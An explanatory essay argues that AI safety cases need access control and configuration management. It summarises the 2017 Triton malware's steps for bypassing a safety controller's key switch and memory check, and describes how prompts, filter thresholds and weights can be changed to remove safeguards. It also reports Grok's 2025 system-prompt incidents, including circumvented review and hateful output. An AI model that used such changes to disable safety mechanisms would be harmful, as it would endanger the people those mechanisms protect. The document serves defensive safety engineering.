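# Whether safety assurance of AI systems requires security controls on configuration and access

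## Safety claims, configuration and access

Safety assurance uses argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for nuclear plants and railways, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do it for chatbots, coding agents and the large models underneath them. The usual product is a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Computer security is a separate field with its own standards and specialists, and it deals with who can read, use or change a machine and its contents.

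Safety assurance and security overlap because AI systems are easy to change. Assessors examine a system in one state, but an employee, a supplier or an intruder can later edit its instructions, loosen a filter or give it a new power, often in minutes. Such an edit may switch off a safety mechanism, which is any part of a system whose job is to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter, a limit, a refusal, a monitor or a shutdown function. The assessors' conclusion may then no longer apply to the running system. It is an open question whether a complete safety case therefore requires security controls over who can change the system, and for which systems. Some safety claims may hold however anyone changes the system, and others concern systems that nobody can secure against changes.

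### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the company that builds or runs the plant has to argue that the plant meets it, because the company knows the plant best. A much-cited British defence standard, 00-56, requires a justification that the system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment", so a safety case under that definition does not cover a system in general.

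US definitions limit assurance in the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. Its glossary defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a property stays within set limits for a stated duration and under stated conditions.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most often take this conditional form, supported by test results. They divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report or a log, and an argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim.

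In an invented example, a retailer of paints and cleaning products puts a customer assistant on its website. The assistant is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text), and the retailer restricts it in three ways. The system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives a model ahead of the user's messages) limits product advice to what is in the manufacturers' safety sheets. An output filter scores each draft reply from 0 to 1 for dangerous content and blocks any reply that scores 0.7 or more. A list of permitted tools allows the assistant only to look up an order, open a safety sheet or pass the conversation to an employee.

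The top claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for answering customers' questions about orders and products on this website. Narrower claims sit below it. One is that dangerous advice almost never reaches a customer. The evidence might be a test in which testers put 2,000 hostile questions to the assistant and two dangerous replies got through. The argument is that the testers pushed harder than customers will, so the rate in ordinary use should be no higher. Another claim is that the assistant cannot pay out money. The evidence is the tool list, which contains no refund tool, and an inspection of the code that rejects any call to a tool not on the list. The argument is a simple deduction that the assistant cannot issue refunds without a refund tool.

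The statistical and deductive arguments use different reasoning, but both depend on configuration settings. The test result holds for a threshold of 0.7, and the deduction holds for a list of three tools. Lee and colleagues warn that deductive arguments of this kind need stable premises, and the same is true of the statistical argument.

A government pilot described by Lee and colleagues shows how closely test evidence depends on configuration. The pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the policy documents and scoring rubrics with each bid. Across 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two human reviewers and 2.8% between a human and the AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse than the old. But they measured the 2.8% with one model, one set of instructions and one rubric, so once someone rewrites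 the rubric, the figure no longer describes the process in use.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases more because they seem sensible than because there is conclusive evidence that they work. They also acknowledge that a safety case can become mere paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006. Requiring more documents about passwords and change logs could add to the paperwork without making anyone safer, so the requirement needs a justification.

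### What counts as configuration

Configuration means everything about a system that somebody can change without building a new one. It includes settings, the system prompt, thresholds, tool permissions, software versions, and the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves.

| What someone can change | An example of a harmful change | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
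| System prompt | Delete the sentence that limits advice to the safety sheets | The instruction that keeps advice within vetted text |
| Filter threshold | Raise it from 0.7 to 0.95 | The output filter, which now passes replies it used to block |
| Routing of replies | Send replies in the mobile app straight to the customer | The output filter, for everyone who uses the app |
| List of permitted tools | Add a refund tool | The limit on what the assistant can do |
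| Rights of a permitted tool | Let the order look-up reach every customer's records | The limit on what the assistant can see |
| Weights | Train the model further on replies that never decline | Refusals that the model learned in training |
| Model version | Accept a supplier's replacement model | Learned refusals, and the relevance of all earlier tests |
| Safety sheets | Swap a genuine sheet for an altered one | The vetted source of advice |
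| Logs and alerts | Switch them off | The monitor, and staff's chance of noticing any other change |

Changing some configuration, such as the greeting or the colour of the chat window, doesn't weaken any safeguard. Not every change in the table does harm by itself, either. If the model would decline a dangerous question anyway, a looser filter may make little difference. Lee and colleagues call this a barrier argument: one safeguard can fail without disaster because several independent safeguards stand between the system and the harm. The argument depends on that independence. In the retailer's case, one administrator's password might control the prompt, the threshold and the tool list. These would still be three barriers against a careless customer, but anyone with the password could remove them all.

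The operator does not control every item in the table either. Many AI applications run on a model maintained by another company, which may change it without notice, as Lee and colleagues observe. This undermines the assumption, common in aviation, that the assured configuration stays fixed after certification. They propose that the owners of a safety case renew it with each update, based on a formal change-control procedure, a comparison with the previous version, and an audit trail showing that someone revalidated the case.

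Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to include explicit assumptions and validity conditions, and to expire automatically when a key assumption fails. They also want automated monitoring for configuration drift, which occurs when a running system departs from its approved settings.

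### Control-based and intrinsic claims

How much a configuration change matters depends on the basis for the safety claim. Lee and colleagues distinguish two grounds for claiming that a system will not do something harmful. A control-based claim rests on a restriction placed around the model, such as a filter or a disabled tool. Their examples include a system that can run only approved tools inside an isolated environment, one that cannot connect to the internet, and one that cannot send commands directly to industrial equipment. An intrinsic claim rests on the model itself, which lacks the ability to do the harmful thing or tends to refuse because of its training.

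A claim that an AI system refuses certain requests can be intrinsic or control-based. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant how to make a poisonous gas from two cleaning products, and the assistant refuses. If the model declined because of its training, the claim that it refuses such requests is intrinsic. If the model wrote an answer and the filter caught it, the claim is control-based. Lee and colleagues explicitly put refusals produced by wrappers, filters or middleware in this second category. The customer sees the same words in both cases, but the assessor has to know what produced them, because raising the filter's threshold removes only the filter's refusal.

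Lee and colleagues' example argument for a control-based claim has three premises: the system could cause serious harm but a restriction prevents it, nobody will modify the system so that it can use the dangerous capability, and nobody will steal the weights. The last two are security premises. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on another machine without any filter.

The illustration of an intrinsic argument combines a strong claim with a much weaker one. The strong claim is that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". If that is true, an intruder has no safeguard to switch off. The weaker claim is that training makes the system refuse in the scenarios the testers tried. This describes only the present weights, and fine-tuning (further training that changes a finished model's weights) can change the refusal too. A trained refusal is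 therefore intrinsic in the sense that it sits inside the model, but anyone who can train the model further can still alter it.

Access control already appears as a premise in safety arguments. In one of Lee and colleagues' worked examples, a document-evaluation system counts as safe because it passes four layers of assurance: someone classified its risks and approved it, it passed fairness and robustness tests with more than 95% success, only approved users can modify the model's parameters, and staff detect and log incidents or drift within 24 hours. The example illustrates deductive reasoning, and Lee and colleagues do not argue that every safety case needs the restriction on modifying parameters.

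### Terms from security

Five terms from security recur in everything that follows, and each has a settled meaning.

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may read, use or change something. The definitions under NIST's *access control* entry range from software permissions to the doors of military buildings, but their core is granting or denying specific requests. For the retailer, it determines which employees can open the assistant's settings page and which of them can save changes there.

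Configuration management means recording a system's approved state, approving changes to it, and checking that the system still matches the record. NIST's *configuration management* entry describes control over how people initialise, change and monitor configurations throughout a system's life. The retailer would record the prompt, the 0.7 setting, the three tools and the model version, require a named manager to approve any change, and compare the live system with the record every night.

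NIST defines *integrity* as guarding against improper modification or destruction. An integrity check tests whether software, data or settings are still in their approved state. Some checks detect accidental changes but not deliberate ones, which Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) illustrate in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which will no longer match if noise garbles the text. But an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum. To detect that, Alice needs a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Similarly, a nightly comparison of the assistant's settings with a stored checksum would reveal a corrupted file but miss an intruder who had replaced both the file and the checksum.

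Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights required for its task. NIST's *least privilege* entry covers users and the processes that act for them, so it applies to the assistant as much as to the staff. For example, a program that answers questions about orders doesn't need to write to its own settings file.

Separation of duties (SoD) means that no one person or program can both make and approve a sensitive change. In the payroll example from NIST's *SoD* entry, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A stricter form is the two-person rule, which lets any authorised user begin an operation but requires a different authorised user to complete it. NIST also publishes a large catalogue of controls for putting these principles into practice.

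### Whether safety and security belong together

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and security as its resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical system can have perfectly secure records while bias in its training data leads to wrong diagnoses.

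Lin and colleagues want to keep the words "safety" and "security" apart because the methods differ, as a checksum differs from an authentication code, and because a funder or legislator who confuses the two may pay for the wrong remedy. They object to the broad use of "safety" in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts malicious use of AI as a safety risk. A 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and co-authors, which Lin and colleagues discuss at length, argues against strict separation. It holds that risk management should cover both, since an attack can invalidate a safety measure such as a content filter, and in such cases safety depends on security.

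The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Lin and colleagues accept that safety can depend on security. They write that emergency shutdown mechanisms need protection, just as a building's fire-suppression system needs protection against tampering, and they recommend a single framework for managing both kinds of risk. They still defend a distinction between the two terms and between the methods used for each. Brundage and colleagues go further towards joint practice. They would have auditors verify a company's safety and security claims in the same programme of work, arguing that risk emerges from software, hardware and governance together. The definition under NIST's *System Assurance* entry also covers both, requiring justified confidence that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities.

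Safety-case research is less closely connected to work on security. The review by Lee and colleagues excluded studies of security, privacy and access control unless they were framed as AI or safety assurance. At most a tenth of the studies it included linked safety claims to monitoring and governance after deployment, which is where an unapproved change would be discovered.

Intent is also an awkward criterion for classifying configuration changes. If an employee of the retailer raises the filter threshold because customers have complained about blocked replies, and an intruder later raises it to the same value out of malice, Lin and colleagues' definitions make the first a safety problem and the second a security problem. Yet both changes let the same replies through and remove the support for the same safety claim. A change log with an approval rule would deal with the employee's change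 but would not stop an intruder who can edit the log, so the distinction still has some use even for someone who wants safety and security assessed together.

### Three demands on an enforcement mechanism

Computer security faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it could not satisfy itself that any machine on the market would keep their files apart. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) explained on behalf of a panel of specialists that a single hostile user who could write programs might modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. This risk contributed strongly to the reluctance to certify any such system as secure.

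The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The list can be pictured as a grid in which each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object such as a file, and each cell holds the permitted actions (read, write, execute). The retailer's tool list is a very small grid with the assistant as its only subject.

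Anderson required the hardware and software that do the checking to be always invoked, protected from tampering, and small enough to verify.

"Always invoked" means that no program bypasses the check. Anderson treated any program that has to be exempt as part of the security apparatus, so it too must resist tampering and be open to full analysis. The mobile app that sends replies straight to customers fails this requirement, however good the filter is.

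Anderson thought protection from tampering hardly needed a defence. The report's companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), adds that if someone can alter the mechanism, by program or by hand, nobody can guarantee its integrity or base a certification on it. Alteration by hand includes an employee changing the configuration on a settings page.

The demand for smallness concerns evidence. People must be able to analyse and test the mechanism so completely that they know it works in all cases, and Anderson saw no basis for certification without that. Break-in exercises were no substitute. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but after a team fails, the most anyone can conclude is that the state of the system's security is unknown. (No team known to the panel had failed.)

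Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell machine then in use. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The whole operating system could not serve as the reference monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also already broken into it.

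The retailer's safety mechanisms meet this standard to different degrees. The code that compares a requested tool with a list of three could be a few lines long, and one engineer could check it in an afternoon. If an output filter is built on a neural network, engineers can verify the code that calls the network but can learn how the network behaves only by sampling. A trained refusal is not a separate component, so engineers cannot isolate and inspect it. Anderson was writing about secret files, and the demands apply to safety mechanisms by analogy. They also assume other safeguards that the reference monitor does not provide, including reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine and secure communications.

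### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case for bringing security controls into safety assurance runs as follows.

1. A safety claim about an AI system concerns the system as its assessors examined it, in a particular configuration and for a stated use.
2. Some changes to that configuration, including changes to the weights, disable or weaken a safety mechanism on which the claim rests.
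3. After such a change the claim lapses, because the evidence describes a system that is no longer running.
4. Such changes are a realistic possibility: people or programs with the necessary access exist, and they may make the change by mistake, for convenience or out of malice.
5. The safety case therefore needs evidence that access control and secure configuration prevent these changes, or detect them in time.

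A claim that lapses in the third step loses its support. The changed system may be safe, and a new assessment might show that, but until then nobody is entitled to rely on the old conclusion. The fourth step is a factual matter that has to be settled case by case, using incidents, experiments and knowledge of who holds which rights. The meaning of "in time" in the fifth step depends on the harm. For a refund tool added without approval, a nightly check might catch the loss while it is still small. For a filter that protects a customer from a poisonous gas, a day may be far too long.

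A developer can try to avoid the argument's second step by making a claim that no available change would defeat. For example, the retailer might remove the language model and have the assistant choose from forty replies that a chemist has approved. An intruder could then no longer defeat the claim by editing the filter's threshold, but could still do so by editing the replies.

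## A safety controller reprogrammed by intruders, 2017

In the summer of 2017, intruders reprogrammed safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers contained no AI and ran fixed rules such as "if the pressure passes this value, close that valve". Engineers could say exactly what the controllers should do and roughly how often they would fail, so the effect of a change on the safety claim is easy to trace and even to calculate. This makes the case a clearer test of the argument than one involving a language model, where one can always ask whether the model would have behaved well despite the change.

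The malware has three names. Security companies called it Triton or Trisis, and US government analysts called it HatMan.

### The controllers and their key

Plants like this one use one set of computers to run the process and another, the safety instrumented system, to shut it down when conditions become dangerous. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, explains that the controllers in these safety systems are designed mainly for reliability and predictable failure. A controller often has several main processors and tests itself for anomalies. If it breaks down, it does so in a way that engineers have planned for. The Saudi plant used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric to supervise equipment for managing burners and recovering sulphur. A malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas, according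 to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

Engineers load programs with new rules into a Triconex controller over a network, from a workstation that runs the maker's software. The controller accepts new programs when its physical key switch is set to PROGRAM and rejects them when it is set to RUN or REMOTE. Nobody can turn the key over the internet, which makes it a useful access control, but the controller had little other protection. ICS-CERT found that the network protocol for loading programs required neither authentication nor encryption. Engineers could limit access to a list of permitted network addresses, but an intruder on their workstation would be using a permitted address.

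### From the office network to the controllers

The fullest account of the intrusion is a US indictment, so its details are allegations. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the accused, Evgeny Gladkikh, as a programmer at an institute affiliated with the Russian defence ministry.

According to Dark Reading's summary, Gladkikh and others entered the company's office network in May 2017. They went on to a historian, a server that stores readings from the plant, and from there used stolen credentials to reach an engineering workstation. The workstation belonged to the system that ran the process, but it was also connected to the safety controllers. Some controllers would not accept new code until someone turned a key. Others were in program mode while the plant was running, and the intruders chose those. Jeffries,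 Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, fault the plant for not properly separating the safety network from the others and for poor security practices that left the controllers open to programming.

CISA's *HatMan* (2019), a later analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reconstructs what the malware did to a controller.

1. A script on the workstation imitates the maker's software, connects to the controller, and checks that the key is at PROGRAM and the existing rules are running.
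2. The script adds a small program to those rules, using a feature that lets engineers load changes without stopping the controller.
3. The small program exploits a flaw in the firmware (the controller's built-in software) to gain full rights over the processor.
4. It copies a hidden component into working memory, alters a check that compares working memory with permanent memory, and redirects one network command to the hidden component.
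5. The script overwrites the small program with one that does nothing.

From then on, an intruder with access to any device on the safety network could read or change the controller's memory or run new code, whatever the position of the key. Turning the key back to RUN would have locked out engineers but not the intruders. Only a full reset would have removed the hidden component.

The controller's protections failed two of Anderson's three requirements for an enforcement mechanism. The key was no longer always invoked once the hidden component provided a way around it, and the memory check was not protected against a program with full rights. *TRISIS Malware*, an early report by Dragos (2017), stated that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products, but CISA later described one in firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. However, the intruders could exploit that flaw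 only after loading a program, which a key set to RUN would have prevented.

### Two shutdowns

The first attempt, in June 2017, triggered an emergency shutdown within minutes. Jeffries and colleagues report that the specialists who supported the plant's safety system did not recognise an attack. Julian Gutmanis, who responded to the second shutdown, later called the narrow investigation of the first a missed opportunity to identify the attackers, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019).

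The intruders returned with a version of the malware tailored to the plant's controller model, and within hours it had copied itself to other controllers. At 7:43 p.m. on Friday, 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the plant offline. Control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, the opening of a press investigation carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

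This time the responders found the malware. The security company FireEye, quoted in ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage*, traced the shutdown to application code that failed a validation check between redundant processors. The controllers then went into a safe failed state and stopped the process. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the intruders had stopped the plant by accident while still working on a way to damage it. The plant was down for several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), or for more than a week, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attack techniques.

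A self-test stopped the process safely although nobody at the plant had recognised an attack, which could count as a success for ordinary safety engineering. But the test compared the processors with one another, so it would presumably have missed a change made correctly to all of them. CISA also reports that, in tests with its known bugs fixed, the hidden component could run any code the testers chose. The plant's safety therefore depended partly on the intruders' programming errors, which cannot be used as evidence in a safety case.

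Triton supports the second, third and fourth steps of the argument. A configuration change could disable the safety mechanism, the tests of the original rules no longer applied to what the controllers were running, and someone had the skill and the will to make the change. The attack doesn't show how common such people are. Jeffries and colleagues call it the first publicly reported attack of its kind on a safety instrumented system.

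### Security-informed safety

Some safety engineers had anticipated the problem. In 2013 Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud presented a paper called *Security-Informed Safety: If it's not secure, it's not safe*. In a later article, *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield restate its position that a safety case is "incomplete and unconvincing without a consideration of the impact of security".

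Safety cases have relied on the assumption that malware could not affect bespoke hardware and software, or that attackers could not reach a system separated from the outside world by an "air gap". These assumptions no longer hold. The Triton malware was written for one controller model and a small range of firmware versions, so the equipment's rarity did not protect it, and the separation between networks at the Saudi plant did not keep the intruders out.

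Netkachova and Bloomfield define safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. This distinction suits configuration changes better than Lin and colleagues' test of intent, because careless and malicious changes both come from outside the system.

They found that a significant portion of a safety case has to change. The case has to cover the integrity of the supply chain, malicious events after deployment, which will vary as the threats do, and security controls that weaken as attackers improve, which may shorten the equipment's useful life. It also needs a new assessment of whether the safety barriers are effective and independent, and whether someone could use the device to attack itself or others. The design may also need changes to deal with configuration, training, vulnerabilities and the way people use the system.

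The Saudi plant's process control and safety systems were no more independent against an intruder than the retailer's three safeguards behind one password. An engineer who considers only random faults can multiply the two systems' small probabilities of failure to get a much smaller probability that both fail. That calculation doesn't hold if an intruder controls a workstation with access to both systems, because the intruder could make both fail together.

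Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, propose going through an existing safety case claim by claim to find the assumptions that would fail if somebody meant harm. Their example is a fast-food coffee cup. The original case assumes that the cup contains no toxic material and relies on storage instructions and a weekly check, all of which depends on people doing the right thing. The revised case restricts and monitors access to the storage area, vets the people who enter, and has at least two people make the weekly check and record it in a form nobody can alter.

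A safety case for a Triconex controller would be vulnerable in its assumption that the controller runs the rules its engineers tested. A test report and a change procedure support that assumption only if everyone who can load a program follows the procedure. The revised case would also need evidence about the key and about which machines can reach the controller.

Bandur and colleagues concede that this method is not a full security analysis, but they hope it can protect safety without one, which would limit the extra paperwork. They also argue that protection against accidents is not enough. For example, a lid may survive a knock, but somebody could damage it beforehand without the customer noticing.

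International standards have moved cautiously in the same direction. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires analysts to consider hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action. If such action is foreseeable, they "should" carry out a security threat analysis, and if that identifies threats, they should carry out a vulnerability analysis to specify security requirements. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, uses "shall" to require a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system.

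### What an unnoticed alteration does to the figures

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level. For a function that has to act only rarely, the level depends on the probability that it fails when needed. The range for level 3 is 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, or between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 1,000. Level 2 covers 10⁻³ to 10⁻², and level 1 covers 10⁻² to 10⁻¹. Engineers normally calculate the probability from random hardware faults. To include unauthorised changes, they could use this formula:

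P(failure on demand) = P(fails if intact) × (1 − a) + P(fails if altered) × a

Here *a* is the share of time that the function spends in an altered state. Take an invented function that fails in 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands when intact, which puts it in level 3, and always fails when altered. Suppose someone alters it once in ten years and nobody notices for 18 days. Eighteen days out of about 3,650 gives *a* ≈ 0.005, and the total is about 0.0054. The function now belongs in level 2, although no component has become less reliable. (Whether anyone can put a frequency on a deliberate act is disputed.)

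If staff instead compare the controller's rules with the approved copy once a day, and an alteration is equally likely at any hour, it lasts half a day on average.

| Average time until staff find the alteration | Share of time altered (*a*) | Probability of failure on demand | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 0 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| Half a day (daily check) | 0.00014 | 0.00064 | 3 |
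| 3.5 days (weekly check) | 0.00096 | 0.0015 | 2 |
| 18 days | 0.0049 | 0.0054 | 2 |
| 60 days | 0.016 | 0.017 | 1 |

Staff have to find the alteration within about 1.8 days on average for the function to stay at level 3. A weekly check is too slow, and taking 60 days to find it, roughly the time between the two shutdowns at the Saudi plant, would lower the function by two levels.

The daily figure assumes the check catches every alteration. If it misses one in ten, and that one lasts the full 18 days, the average duration rises to 2.25 days and the probability to 0.0011, which is back in level 2. This is a practical concern because Triton altered a memory check. If a controller inspects itself, malware with full rights may be able to falsify the result, so the comparison has to run on a machine the intruder doesn't control.

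### An intruder who also causes the emergency

The formula assumes that alterations and emergencies occur independently. This assumption is reasonable for an engineer's mistake, since a wrong setting doesn't make the pressure rise, but it can be badly wrong for an intruder's changes.

If the process needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, a failure probability of 0.0054 means that the shutdown fails when needed about once in 1,850 years. But if the person who alters the safety function also drives the process into danger while the function is out of action, every alteration leads to a failed shutdown. That means a failed shutdown every ten years.

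The daily check that restored the function to level 3 in the table hardly helps against an intruder. If the intruder needs an hour between altering the function and causing the emergency, there is only a 1 in 24 chance that a check falls within that hour and stops the attack.

ICS-CERT noted that Triton does nothing catastrophic by itself, because a safety system doesn't directly control the process, but that attackers could cause physical harm by degrading the safety system and the process together. CISA later thought it very likely that a second component existed for attacking process control, though none had been found. The workstation that the intruders reached in Saudi Arabia was already part of the process control system.

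The fifth step of the argument requires evidence that security controls prevent harmful changes or detect them in time. A daily check may well catch careless changes by staff soon enough. But an intruder who can choose when the emergency happens leaves so little time that the case has to rely mainly on prevention or an immediate alarm.

### Conflicts between safety and security measures

Many systems in rail transport and power plants are fail-stop, meaning that they halt when something goes seriously wrong. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that this makes denial of service, an attack that puts a system out of use, relatively easy. The attacker only has to cause a fault, which Triton's operators did twice, apparently by accident. Stopping a refinery is expensive but safe, whereas cutting off electricity is itself harmful. In Ukraine in December 2015, intruders disconnected 30 substations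 and cut off 80,000 customers. An integrity check that halts the process at every mismatch gives an attacker another way to stop it.

Netkachova and Bloomfield argue for resilience, which means planning for recovery as well as for a safe stop. Jeffries and colleagues recommend spare hardware, backup copies of software and firmware, and enough other layers of protection to keep operating while engineers restore the safety system.

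Access control can also delay staff in an emergency. Locking an operator's terminal for fifteen minutes after five wrong passwords is a sensible defence against guessing, but a frightened operator might mistype the password five times during a gas leak and then be unable to act. Designers can avoid this by separating the power to stop the process from the power to change its rules. Anyone in the control room can press a wired stop button without logging in, while loading new rules requires a key and a second person's approval. This works only where stopping is safe. Jeffries and colleagues want operating plans to include manual shutdown for times when the safety system is not fully working, and CISA's 2022 advisory recommends regular tests of manual controls.

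Engineers may have to reprogram a plant's safety controllers fairly often as conditions change, and ICS-CERT thinks the key switch can rarely be left at RUN permanently. The FBI recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever a key is at PROGRAM, a change procedure for key positions, and regular audits of the physical keys. At the Saudi plant, such an alarm could have alerted operators to the controllers left at PROGRAM before the intruders found them. Digital signatures on new programs are a weaker substitute. Later Triconex models have this feature, but CISA calls it a stop-gap at best, because the signing certificates are on the programming workstation, where an intruder could use them.

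Isolating the safety system prevents a data historian from collecting its live readings, because the historian needs a connection. ICS-CERT accepts that some plants need this connection. For those plants, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets readings out but blocks incoming commands.

Safety and security needs are harder to reconcile for software updates. Security specialists want a known flaw fixed quickly, but new firmware changes the configuration that the safety assessors examined and needs testing before it goes into a live plant. Schneider Electric released corrected firmware in June 2018. Almost four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable.

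Some safeguards have no software for an intruder to alter. Jeffries and colleagues mention pressure relief valves, dikes to contain hazardous material, and safety logic built from electrical relays, which carries a lower risk of cyberattack. A mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure regardless of what software the controllers are running. A safety claim that relies only on the valve therefore doesn't depend on network security, although someone must still protect the valve from physical tampering.

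## Changes to Grok's system prompt, 2025

Changing a chatbot's behavior can take one sentence of English, whereas the intruders in Saudi Arabia needed custom malware and a firmware flaw to change what a safety controller did. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It runs as an app and also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Three times in 2025, changes to its instructions led it to give answers that xAI then disowned, and xAI traced all three incidents to changes made inside the company.

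Grok's slanted, false or hateful answers are a different kind of harm from a gas release, but they matter here because the system prompt is also a safety mechanism. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists the prompt among its safeguards against misuse, alongside safety training and filters. The prompt instructs the model to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. The framework also requires that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before it is released. A later edit to the prompt can invalidate any measurement of that rate.

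### Three changes in six months

In February, several X users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had thought the change would help and had released it without asking anyone. Evidently one person could both write and release a new prompt. Users noticed the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed it once they pointed it out. xAI gave no times, and Nolan says only that the censorship was brief. Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", but it was people outside xAI who caught the change, after it had gone live.

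At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users who asked about a streaming service's name or a baseball player's salary got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

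xAI explained itself late the next day. This time a control had existed: the company had a code review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the change had "circumvented" it, in the word that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes. xAI did not disclose who had done it or how, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Grok produced its own version of the instruction when users asked, but a language model can invent such details.

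The cause of the July incident is harder to establish. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from members of Congress (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The new line was an obvious possible cause. xAI removed it the same day (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

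Later that week, xAI gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement at length, and the website *Groks instructies* reproduces the technical details. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot began adding a set of withdrawn instructions to the prompt. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. Staff traced the behaviour to three lines by removing instructions and testing what remained. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others were instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. xAI said that the three lines together led Grok to echo whatever hatred was already in a thread.

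This explanation fits the timing better, because the public line had been in place for about two days before the trouble began. On 15 July, xAI also restored a prompt permitting "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, so the company presumably didn't think that line was the cause. But outsiders have only xAI's statement as evidence that the three lines were running. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that he searched the history of Grok's published prompts for the first of the three and did not find it.

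According to xAI, nobody bypassed an approval or meant to change the instructions in July. A reviewer who looked only at the approved prompt would have found nothing wrong, because the extra lines came from elsewhere in the code. The missing control was a check that compared the approved prompt with the complete text that reached the model.

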